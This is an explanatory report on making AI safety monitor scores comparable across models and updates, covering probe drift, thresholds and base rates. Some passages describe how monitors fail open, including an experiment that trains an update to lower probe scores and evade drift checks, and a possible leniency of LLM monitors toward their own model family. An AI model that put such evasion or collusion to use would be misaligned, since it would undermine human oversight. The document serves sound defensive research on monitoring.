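# Making safety monitor scores comparable across AI models

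## What a monitor score is and what it can mean

A safety monitor assigns a risk score to a user's prompt, an AI model's answer, an action the model takes as an agent, or the model's internal state. The monitored model is the AI model whose behaviour the monitor scores. When a score reaches a chosen level, the monitor raises an alarm, which may block the answer, pass the case to a slower and better check, or bring in a human reviewer. AI companies run monitors because training alone does not reliably stop a model from complying with harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, describes classifiers that read the internal activations of two deployed models and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it.

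An organisation that runs many models and replaces them every few months would like a given score to mean the same thing on all of them, but it usually doesn't. A score of 0.9 can go with very different false alarm rates on one model and its successor, and nobody can tell this from the score alone. Speaker recognition, biometrics and medicine have the same problem with their own scores and have developed remedies. Which remedy fits depends on where the score comes from and on what "the same" means, because the phrase has at least three meanings that differ in practice.

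### Where the number comes from

Three kinds of monitor are in common use: text classifiers, language models that give a rating on request, and activation probes.

A text classifier is a model that developers have trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. Many are themselves language models whose answer is a single word. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a platform of such guards, spells out how the word becomes a number. Before the guard writes its first token, it computes a raw value (a logit) for each candidate, z_safe and z_unsafe, and the score is

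p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)).

Equal logits give a score of 0.5, a gap of 2 in favour of "unsafe" gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The score is the guard's probability of writing "unsafe" rather than the alternative, which is not necessarily the probability that the text is harmful. To find out whether 88% of the texts that score 0.88 are harmful, one has to count how many of them are.

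Other text classifiers use other scales. In *FlexGuard* (2026), the guard writes a harm category and a numeric risk score as ordinary text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then subtracts the logarithm of the second probability from that of the first. On that scale 0 is neutral and 0.9 is a mild lean towards "unsafe", whereas 0.9 from a guard that compares two words is a strong lean.

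The second kind of monitor is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines such a monitor as a model paired with a prompt, so changing either produces a different monitor. The model reads the record of an agent's run, excluding the agent's private reasoning, then writes out its own reasoning and ends with a whole number from 1 to 10 for how suspicious the run looks. Asking for a number worked much better than asking for a yes or no when the monitor was allowed only a few false alarms. If the model refuses to answer or the software cannot read its score, the software records a 5, so a 5 may mean either moderate suspicion or no judgement at all.

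Monitoring prompts can be long. Apollo Research, which builds monitors for AI agents, starts from a prompt of about 281 lines in *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026). Its 15 components include a definition of the failure, a structure for the reasoning and an example. Giving different models the same detailed rubric does not put their scores on the same scale. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models rated the severity of 2,904 records of coding sessions, from 1 for no issue to 10 for catastrophic and irreversible harm. In one session, the agent was asked to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated this 2 and GPT-5.5 rated it 7. The reference answer was 8, but it also came from a pipeline of language models, so it does not fully settle which model was right. These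 ratings also measure how bad a failure is, not how likely it is that one took place, so a threshold of 7 on the severity scale has no natural equivalent on a probability scale.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee misconduct from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps, ran each model several times on the same case and used the share of "unethical" verdicts as its probability. Most models were overconfident, with probabilities clustered at the extremes, while human ratings of the same cases were spread roughly evenly. For each decision, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) recorded both the model's probability for the answer it chose and the confidence it stated on a scale of 1 to 10. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%.

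An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a long vector of numbers for every token at every layer. The probe takes the vectors from one middle layer, multiplies each by a fixed set of weights, averages over the tokens and adds a constant. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), then maps the result, z, to a score between 0 and 1. Engineers fit the weights and the constant beforehand on prompts with known labels. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes its activations anyway. The best probes at Google DeepMind performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Some designs produce a score at every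 token. *PGuard* (2026) does this in the same pass through the model that predicts the next token, so one answer yields a series of scores.

A text classifier or a rating model can score text from any monitored model, but a probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one particular model. Updating that model changes the activations that the weights multiply.

### Thresholds and error rates

The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor can make two kinds of error, raising an alarm on a benign case or missing a harmful one. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that reach the threshold. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that reach it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The pair of rates at a given threshold is the monitor's operating point.

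Operating points can differ widely even when models get the same items and the same question, as they did in Hu's comparison. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Nobody had tuned a threshold for either model, so the difference came from the models' own habits of answering.

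When developers can choose a threshold, they usually set it for a particular model and type of input. Each trained *PGuard* model has its own thresholds, which differ between user queries and responses and between inputs with and without images. A monitor can also have two thresholds. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, prompts with low probe scores pass, prompts with high scores count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest, about 8% of prompts. Whole-number ratings limit the choice of threshold. A scale from 1 to 10 has only ten possible thresholds, possibly none of which gives the desired false-positive rate. Apollo Research points out that averaging ratings from several models produces fractional scores, which allow a finer choice.

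A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as per check or per task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows the difference for a monitor that scores an agent at several points in one task. If each benign check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a task with ten checks has a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of at least one false alarm, about eight times the per-check rate.

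To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a benign one. A monitor that gives every case a 5 has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that places every harmful case above every benign one has an AUROC of 1. No threshold appears in the formula. It averages over all pairs of cases, while an alarm with a low false-positive rate depends on the few benign cases that score highest.

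Gao found an extreme example in AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. One activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. If benign and harmful scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.922 would correspond to about 64% detection at that false-alarm rate. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC counts single attempts, while the 5% false-alarm limit covers ten attempts at the same task. Gao had also required at least 40 harmful cases and so labels the result as insufficiently supported, but the gap is still large.

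The last of the basic quantities is a property of the traffic. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, and it varies enormously with what one counts. *PreAct-Bench* puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of those that deployed models receive. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy, a rate almost a thousand times lower. (The harassment figure counts violations in the model's own output, before any outside safeguard steps in.)

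### One monitor before and after an update

Suppose a monitor's benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and its harmful scores follow N(3,1). To get 1% false positives, the operator sets the threshold at 2.326, which 1% of benign scores exceed. The mean harmful score is 0.674 above the threshold, so 75% of harmful scores exceed it. The operating point is therefore 1% false positives and 75% detection. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is the standard normal probability below 3/√2, or 0.983.

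Now the developer updates the monitored model, and every score s becomes 0.5 + 1.2s. Benign scores now follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, and harmful scores follow one with mean 4.1 and the same standard deviation. The change preserves the order of the cases, so the AUROC is still 0.983. But the threshold of 2.326 is now only 1.52 standard deviations above the benign mean, down from 2.33. False positives rise from 1% to about 6.4%, and detection rises from 75% to about 93%.

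In 100,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful, the update increases the monitor's false alarms from 999 to about 6,400 and its correct alarms from 75 to 93. A team that checked only the AUROC would not detect this change.

The shift of 0.5 alone would raise the false-positive rate to 3.4%, and the stretch by 1.2 alone would raise it to 2.6%. The increase is proportionally larger at stricter thresholds, which monitors on heavy traffic need. With both changes, an operator who had started from 10% false positives would end up at 26%, about two and a half times the target, and one who had started from 0.1% would end up at 1.5%, fifteen times the target.

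In this example, the old threshold corresponds to 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.326 = 3.29 on the new scale, and moving the threshold there restores both the 1% and the 75%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper on the tools that American courts use to predict violence before trial, proves the general rule. If a function f is strictly increasing, then "the score is at least t" and "the rescaled score is at least f(t)" pick out the same cases, so every error rate carries over. Such rescaling can therefore correct a misplaced threshold, but it cannot make a monitor better at telling harmful cases from benign ones.

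In practice, no formula describes how a model update will change monitor scores, and the scores of benign and harmful cases may change differently. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that one false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC hardly changed.

### Three meanings of "the same score"

A score of 2.326 no longer means the same thing after the update. What it meant before is hard to state because at least three different facts are associated with any score.

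One is its rank among benign cases, the share of benign cases that score at least as high. Another is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the score is for a harmful case than for a benign one. For the original N(0,1) and N(3,1) scores, dividing one bell curve by the other gives exp(3s − 4.5). And there is the probability that a case with this score is harmful, which depends on the base rate as well. Bayes' rule in its odds form connects the two:

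odds of harm given the score = likelihood ratio × base rate / (1 − base rate).

The original scores, before any update, already show that these facts differ.

| Score | Benign cases at or above it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm, base rate 1 in 1,000 | Probability of harm, base rate 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 12 | 1.2% | 20% |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 90 | 8% | 65% |
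| 3.8 | 0.007% | 992 | 50% | 95% |

A score of 1.5 is higher than 93% of benign traffic, but it is not evidence of harm, because harmful and benign cases are equally likely to receive it. A score of 2.326 is higher than 99% of benign traffic, yet if one case in a thousand is harmful, a case with that score has only about a 1% chance of being harmful. At that base rate, a case needs a score of 3.80 to be as likely harmful as benign. If one case in fifty is harmful, it needs only 2.80.

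The update makes all three readings of 2.326 wrong. A score of 2.326 on the new scale corresponds to 1.52 on the old one. It now marks the top 6.4% of benign cases, and its likelihood ratio has dropped from 12 to about 1.07, so it gives almost no evidence of harm. Here, reversing the formula would restore every column of the table, because the same formula moved all the scores. On another monitored model, one column can change while another stays the same. If benign scores stayed at N(0,1) but harmful ones centred on 4, a score of 2.326 would still mark the top 1% of benign cases, but its likelihood ratio would fall to 3.7 because few harmful cases would score so low.

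An alarm and an individual score have different likelihood ratios. Pollanen calculates the alarm's ratio by dividing the detection rate by the false-positive rate, which for the original monitor gives 75% / 1% = 75. That figure averages over every score from 2.326 upwards, including the very high ones, whereas a case that only just reaches the threshold has a ratio of 12. The alarm's ratio and the base rate together determine how often alarms are right. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 100,000 cases include 100 harmful ones and produce 75 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm is right about 7% of the time. With the same monitor, threshold and error rates but a base rate of 1 in 50, they include 2,000 harmful cases and produce 1,500 correct alarms and 980 false ones, so an alarm is right about 60% of the time. *PreAct-Bench* makes the same point with a weaker detector, whose 90% detection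 rate and 10% false-positive rate yield alarms that are right 44% of the time at a base rate of 8%.

Better arithmetic on a monitor's scores will not make up for a low base rate. By Pollanen's formula, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of 49 to be correct half the time at a base rate of 2%, 99 at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. At the rate OpenAI forecast for harassment, about one in 156 of the example monitor's alarms would be correct.

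Which meaning an organisation should hold constant depends on the decision it has to make. Rank suits decisions about how many false alarms to accept, such as how many harmless requests a company will tolerate blocking or how many needless cases its reviewers can read in a day. Gao defines the goal as the highest detection rate that keeps false alarms under a fixed limit. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, setting thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Nearly all of those conversations are benign, so the flag rate approximates the false-positive rate without anyone having to label the data. Setting a threshold this way doesn't measure how well the classifier detects attacks. To find out what attackers could get past the classifiers, the team needed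 people to spend over 1,700 hours trying to evade them.

Sometimes scores only need to put trajectories in the right order. Apollo Research gives the example of a reviewer who wants the worst 50 trajectories in a batch, and contrasts it with a rule that every score above 8 triggers a review, which needs the numbers themselves to be right. The order is enough only if all the scores in the batch are on one scale. If the batch mixes several monitored models and one tends to get higher scores for no good reason, that model's trajectories will fill the list.

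Likelihood ratios let an organisation combine a probe score, a text classifier's score and a rating for the same case into one verdict. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) applies a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best rule for combining several detectors is a test on the likelihood ratio of their joint output. If two monitors err independently, their ratios multiply. Two scores with a ratio of about 12 each give a combined ratio of about 142. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, one such score puts the chance of harm at 1.2%, and both together put it at about 12%. There is no such rule for ranks. Independence is a strong assumption, however. Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of Claude models used as raters, so a second opinion from the same family adds much less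 than multiplication would suggest. LLaDA-Guard's score is already an estimate of a log likelihood ratio, but most other scores must first be converted.

A likelihood ratio also stays the same when only the base rate changes. This makes it the natural measure for teams with different traffic to share, since each team can apply its own base rate.

The probability of harm is useful for decisions that weigh one kind of error against another. Suppose missing a harmful case is 20 times as bad as reviewing a benign one. Review is then worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. In the original example, a case reaches that probability at a score of 2.80 where one case in 1,000 is harmful, and at 1.80 where one in 50 is. A fixed threshold would therefore be wrong in at least one of the two settings, however stable the monitor. Human reviewers also want a probability,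 since they must judge how likely each case is to be real.

Of the three meanings, probability is the hardest to keep constant, because it changes when the monitored model's behaviour changes, even if the monitor works the same way. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor caught 75% of this content and wrongly flagged 1% of other turns on both models, the share of its alarms that were correct would rise from 3.6% to 5.0%.

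## What happens to scores when the monitored model changes

When a new version replaces the monitored model, an activation probe can give the same prompt a different score, because the probe takes the model's activations as input. A text monitor gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it, apart from any randomness in the monitor itself, so its scores shift only if the new model writes differently. Researchers have measured the effect on probes far more thoroughly than the effect on text monitors.

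### Why a frozen probe's scores move

Training a new probe takes labelled prompts and time, so an operator may prefer to keep the old probe and its threshold, or "freeze" them, when the model changes. Before any sigmoid, the score for a prompt x is

s(x) = w · z(x) + b,

where w holds the probe's weights, b is its constant, and z(x) is the activation vector, with each coordinate rescaled by the mean and standard deviation that it had on the old model. After the update, the same prompt produces a different vector, z(x) + d(x), and its score changes by w · d(x). Only movement along w counts, as Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, explains. Activations can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score.

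The effect on the monitor depends on how w · d(x) varies across prompts. If it is the same for every prompt, all the scores shift by the same amount. If it grows in proportion to the old score, the scores also spread further apart. Neither change affects AUROC, which falls only if the update changes which harmful prompts score above which benign ones.

When the monitored model changes, its activations move mostly in directions the probe doesn't measure, because the probe uses a single direction, w, among thousands. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of only about 0.012 on average, ignoring the sign. But activations can move so far that even a small fraction of the distance matters. Shire and Kim showed this by fine-tuning one model, Mistral-7B v0.1, for 25 steps on different datasets. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, moved the average benign prompt 28.9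 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of a coordinate. The cosine with w was −0.0013, so the movement along w was about −0.04 units. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, moved the average benign prompt 51.2 units at a cosine of 0.041, or about 2.1 units along w. With the threshold frozen, the detection rate rose by 4 points after the general training and by 27 points after the safety training. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training pushing benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, though they have not shown that this is the cause. The damage was greatest at 25 steps and smaller at 100 and 400.

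An update can also rotate the direction that separates harmful prompts from safe ones. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which have learned only to predict text, and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which the safe and unsafe ones share the same alarming words. Geometry explains much of why the change was so small. If rotation were the only change, a probe rotated by an angle θ would keep cos θ of the separation between the two classes, or 82% at 35°. On the reasoning models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos evaluated the probes by how well they rank prompts and did not set a threshold for a target false-positive rate.

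### How often updates damage the ranking

Other updates do damage it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: recognising harmful requests, recognising high-stakes situations, recognising personal information, and distinguishing requests that a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then applied the frozen probes to the models after twelve kinds of update. Each cell was one combination of model, task, update, layer and random seed. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells; the rest were missing because some compressed versions of Gemma did not exist. A cell had a "big drop" if AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and the probe counted as unusable if AUROC ended below 0.70.

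Quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits to reduce the memory and compute it needs, did little harm to the probes. Depending on the method, 0.8% to 3.3% of cells had a big drop, and none of the 840 quantization cells ended with an unusable probe. Fine-tuning caused big drops much more often, in 43% of cells for LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and 54% for QLoRA, which trains the add-on for a quantized model. In each fine-tuning group, 13.75% of probes became unusable. Merging the add-on into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how the operator serves the model. Duan argues that quantization does less damage because developers design it to preserve a model's outputs, which tends to preserve its activations too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

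The monitoring task mattered about as much as the update. Big drops occurred in 57% of the cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions retrained how the model handles personal information, which may partly explain why that probe was fragile. But the refusal probe stayed comparatively stable after a model was trained on refusals, so retraining a behaviour does not always degrade the probe that monitors it.

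Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In most cases, then, the activations still contained the information the probes needed, but the old weights were no longer aligned with it.

The drop in AUROC is a poor guide to how much detection a probe loses at low false-positive rates. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 of AUROC but 11.7 points of detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The median probe for personal information lost more AUROC (0.089) but less detection (6.7 points). These detection figures assume a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the updated model, but a frozen threshold may not give that rate.

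An operator can partly predict which probes an update will make less accurate. Duan fitted predictors to facts available before the update, such as the layer, the task and the probe's original accuracy. On a held-out family of updates, the rank correlation between predicted and actual AUROC change was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best table of past averages. On a held-out model, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.67 against 0.64), but this is a weak test because it used only two models.

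### Error rates at a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim studied 16 public updates of open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters. On the model before each update, they trained a linear probe to separate harmful from benign prompts, chose the layer where it ranked prompts best, and set a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then applied both the probe and the threshold unchanged to the updated model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each and the rest on one, giving 18 combinations of update and dataset.

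Nine cells belong to a first phase, in which most updates turned a base model into a chat model. The other nine belong to a second phase, in which most updates went from one instruction-tuned version to another. Shire and Kim chose the second-phase updates by a written rule before they had any scores. A 1% threshold on 1,000 benign prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so a different sample can give a noticeably different threshold. To average out this variation, Shire and Kim split the benign prompts between threshold-setting and testing in 1,000 different ways.

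A cell counts as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubles (the monitor "fails closed") or falls by at least half (it "fails open"). In the first phase, eight of nine cells failed closed. In the second, two failed closed and one failed open. Seven of the 18 cells show the range of results. The ratios compare the false-positive rate after the update with the rate before it, at thresholds set for rates of 1% and 5%. SFT is training on example answers, and DPO is a later step that trains on preferences between answers.

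| Update | Ratio at 1% | Ratio at 5% | Detection at 1%, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 5.2 | 0.396, 0.791 | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 3.0 | 0.413, 0.681 | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 3.7 | 0.710, 0.898 | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.420, 0.570 | 0.916, 0.916 |
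| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.371, 0.427 | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.829, 0.837 | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.738, 0.365 | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the worst cell, mentioned earlier and found in the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these figures imply because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.) AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that cell and changed by no more than that in any of the 18 cells. By Duan's criteria, none of the probes had gone stale.

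Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, so the harm there was extra false alarms, not missed attacks. After the update from Mistral chat v0.1 to v0.2, by contrast, false positives nearly vanished and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who judged the monitor by complaints about false alarms would have thought it had improved.

A looser threshold reduces the ratio, as the normal-curve arithmetic in the previous section suggests, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of false alarms. At a 5% target, the worst cell has a ratio of 5.2, so the probe still flags roughly a quarter of benign prompts.

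The kind of update seems to matter too. The four steps after SFT in OLMo-2 and in Tulu-3, another openly documented model, all left the false-positive rate between 0.78 and 1.06 times its previous value. *The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim discuss, reports a similar pattern. It applied probes, with a threshold set for 5% false positives, across the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. The ranking held while the threshold drifted, and updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to the base model.

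A probe's false-positive rate can stay stable on one set of benign prompts and change on another. When the monitored model changed from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the rate rose by a factor of only 1.17 on the main dataset but 2.18 on the safe prompts in XSTest.

### The two-moment model and the estimated-rate check

Shire and Kim asked whether the change in false positives comes down to a shift and a stretch of the benign scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities after it. Their two-moment model replaces each old score f(x) with

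f̃(x) = μ₁ + (f(x) − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀,

and counts how many of the results reach the frozen threshold. The worked example in the previous section, where each score s became 0.5 + 1.2s, is a case of this formula with μ₀ = 0, σ₀ = 1, μ₁ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 1.2.

Before they had any second-phase scores, Shire and Kim recorded predictions about how well the model would fit 63 cells (nine updates at seven layers each). The modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of the cells (0.905). The model succeeded in 17 of the 22 cells (0.773) where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, and in 40 of the other 41, where a prediction of no change would also have succeeded.

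The stretch is essential to the model. A version with only the shift got 9 of the 22 cells that moved right. In the first phase, the full model succeeded in 86% of the cells that moved, and the shift alone succeeded in 27%. Both versions need the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, so they can describe what an update did to a monitor but can't forecast it.

The same idea gives a check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps the benign prompts that set the threshold T, runs them through the updated model, and computes

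G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Φ̄(u) is the share of a standard normal distribution above u. G estimates how many times higher the false-positive rate has become. The check raises a flag if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, T was 2.326, so G is 6.4% / 1% = 6.4 and the check flags the update.

Shire and Kim compared it with other checks on the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase.

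| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the benign scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule built from Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly everything because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reacts even to changes that leave the false-positive rate the same. Counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold worked about as well as the formula based on the normal curve, so an operator loses little by counting instead. Directly comparing the two models' activations was not an adequate substitute. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-3-8B, a standard similarity index was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, but the false-positive rate more than tripled.

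Because G depends only on benign prompts, it can miss a loss of detection. Shire and Kim tested this by acting as an attacker who controls the update and trains the model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, detection fell by at least 10 points in three of five attempts, and neither G nor the AUROC rule flagged the change. A small secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category caught all three of those attempts, though Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack's results. This report covers the repairs that both probe studies tested, such as re-setting the threshold on the stored prompts, later with the procedure for a new release.

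### Why the two probe studies disagree

Duan found large AUROC drops in nearly half of the fine-tuning cells, while Shire and Kim found none in 18. Several differences in design could explain this apparent contradiction about ranking. Duan's probes used the last token's activation at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and reported the layer where the probe worked best on the old model. At other layers, the AUROC losses in their first phase reached 0.106. In a second-phase variant that used the last token, one cell lost 0.048 of AUROC, just short of Duan's cut-off, but the variant also changed the layer and regularization strength. Duan's four tasks also included personal information, the most fragile of them, which Shire and Kim did not test.

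These differences don't fully explain why the results differ. Shire and Kim also ran LoRA fine-tunes, in which AUROC fell by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. The models, datasets and amounts of training all differed, and Shire and Kim call the gap unexplained.

The findings are compatible because they describe two separate problems. Fine-tuning can make a probe worse at ranking prompts, while a released update can move scores across the threshold without changing the ranking. An operator who checks for only one of these problems could miss the other.

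Shire and Kim give several reasons for caution about their counts. In the first phase, they gave chat models raw text without the template markers that normally surround a user's message, but in the second phase they used the template. The phases therefore differ in both the kind of update and the input format, and it is unclear which caused the difference between eight damaged cells and three. Three second-phase updates changed the prompt format as well as the weights. Under the main method, two of these failed closed and one was undamaged, but with the last-token variant, two failed open and one was undamaged. Shire and Kim chose the first-phase updates without a written rule. The models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, for which the size of the effect is unknown.

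### Probes on unrelated models

All these updates start from the old model, but a frozen probe is useless between models trained separately. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes performed at chance, even though the two models' activation vectors have the same length. The models can hold similar information, but coordinate 1,000 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 1,000 in the other.

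An alternative is to describe each prompt by how it relates to other prompts. Every model processes the same 600 reference examples, called anchors. For a new case, the software measures the angle between its activations and those of each anchor, and the probe takes the 600 angles as input. On the safety datasets BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on the model that supplied their training data, and 0.864 and 0.836 on other models in the same pool. Results outside the pool were erratic. On BeaverTails, AUROC was 0.792 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.630 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B, although these models gave so few unsafe answers that the estimates are rough. Detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did. The method lets probes use the same input format across models, but there is no evidence yet that they can also use the same threshold.

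### Monitors that read text

Changing the monitored model doesn't affect a text monitor that scores only the user's prompt, as long as the users stay the same. If a monitor scores the model's answers or actions, its inputs may include new phrasing, new ways of refusing and new kinds of partial compliance.

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on answers that ten chat models had given to jailbreak attacks. They measured expected calibration error by grouping a guard's verdicts by confidence, taking the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. The error varied widely with the model that wrote the answers. WildGuard's error was 9% on answers from Qwen and 37% on answers from Koala, while Llama Guard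 2's ranged from 6% on Qwen to 39% on Zephyr. These models are now old, but the pattern matters to any operator who monitors several models and wants to treat a guard's score as a probability.

Liu and colleagues suggest that guards generalise poorly when their training answers all come from one model, as Llama Guard's do. That can't be the full explanation, because WildGuard was trained on answers from a more diverse set of models and still had the third-widest range of the nine.

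Part of the variation may come from how often each chat model complied with the attacks. For example, a guard might report 95% confidence in every verdict, catch 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If half the answers are harmful, 77.5% of its verdicts are correct and its calibration error is 17.5 points. If one in ten is harmful, 91.5% are correct and the error is 3.5 points, even though the guard's error rates are the same. F1, the other measure in the study, also depends on the share of harmful answers. It combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, so a guard with 90% detection and 10% false positives has an F1 of 90% when half the answers are harmful and 64% when a tenth are. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on answers from Llama 2, as would be expected if Llama 2 seldom complied.

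*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) deals with this by using equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for every pair of model and attack in its main comparison. Its human-labelled set covers answers from four open-weight models under several attacks. Four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, were on average only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy depended on the model and attack in ways that were hard to predict. However, the human labellers saw only answers that another classifier had already marked as harmful. The harmless answers in the set are therefore ones that classifier got wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how often the four classifiers would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic.

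A fleet operator needs to know one text monitor's false-positive rate, at one threshold, on ordinary benign output from several models, and none of these measurements quite provides that. Shire and Kim's design would work for this with little change, since it requires only benign prompts, the models and a count of scores above the threshold.

The detection rate also depends on the monitored model. According to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), models and their monitors tend to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. A monitor therefore catches more of the blunt requests that the model would have refused anyway than of the indirectly worded ones that the model answers. The paper recommends measuring detection only on harmful requests that the model would answer. By that measure, a monitor's detection rate can change when a new model refuses different requests,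 even if the monitor scores every text as before.

### Leniency towards a monitor's own family

When the monitor is a language model, it may score text from models in its own family more leniently, which would give those models systematically lower risk scores than others in the fleet. This bias is hard to measure because a low flag rate for the monitor's own family could also mean that those models are safer.

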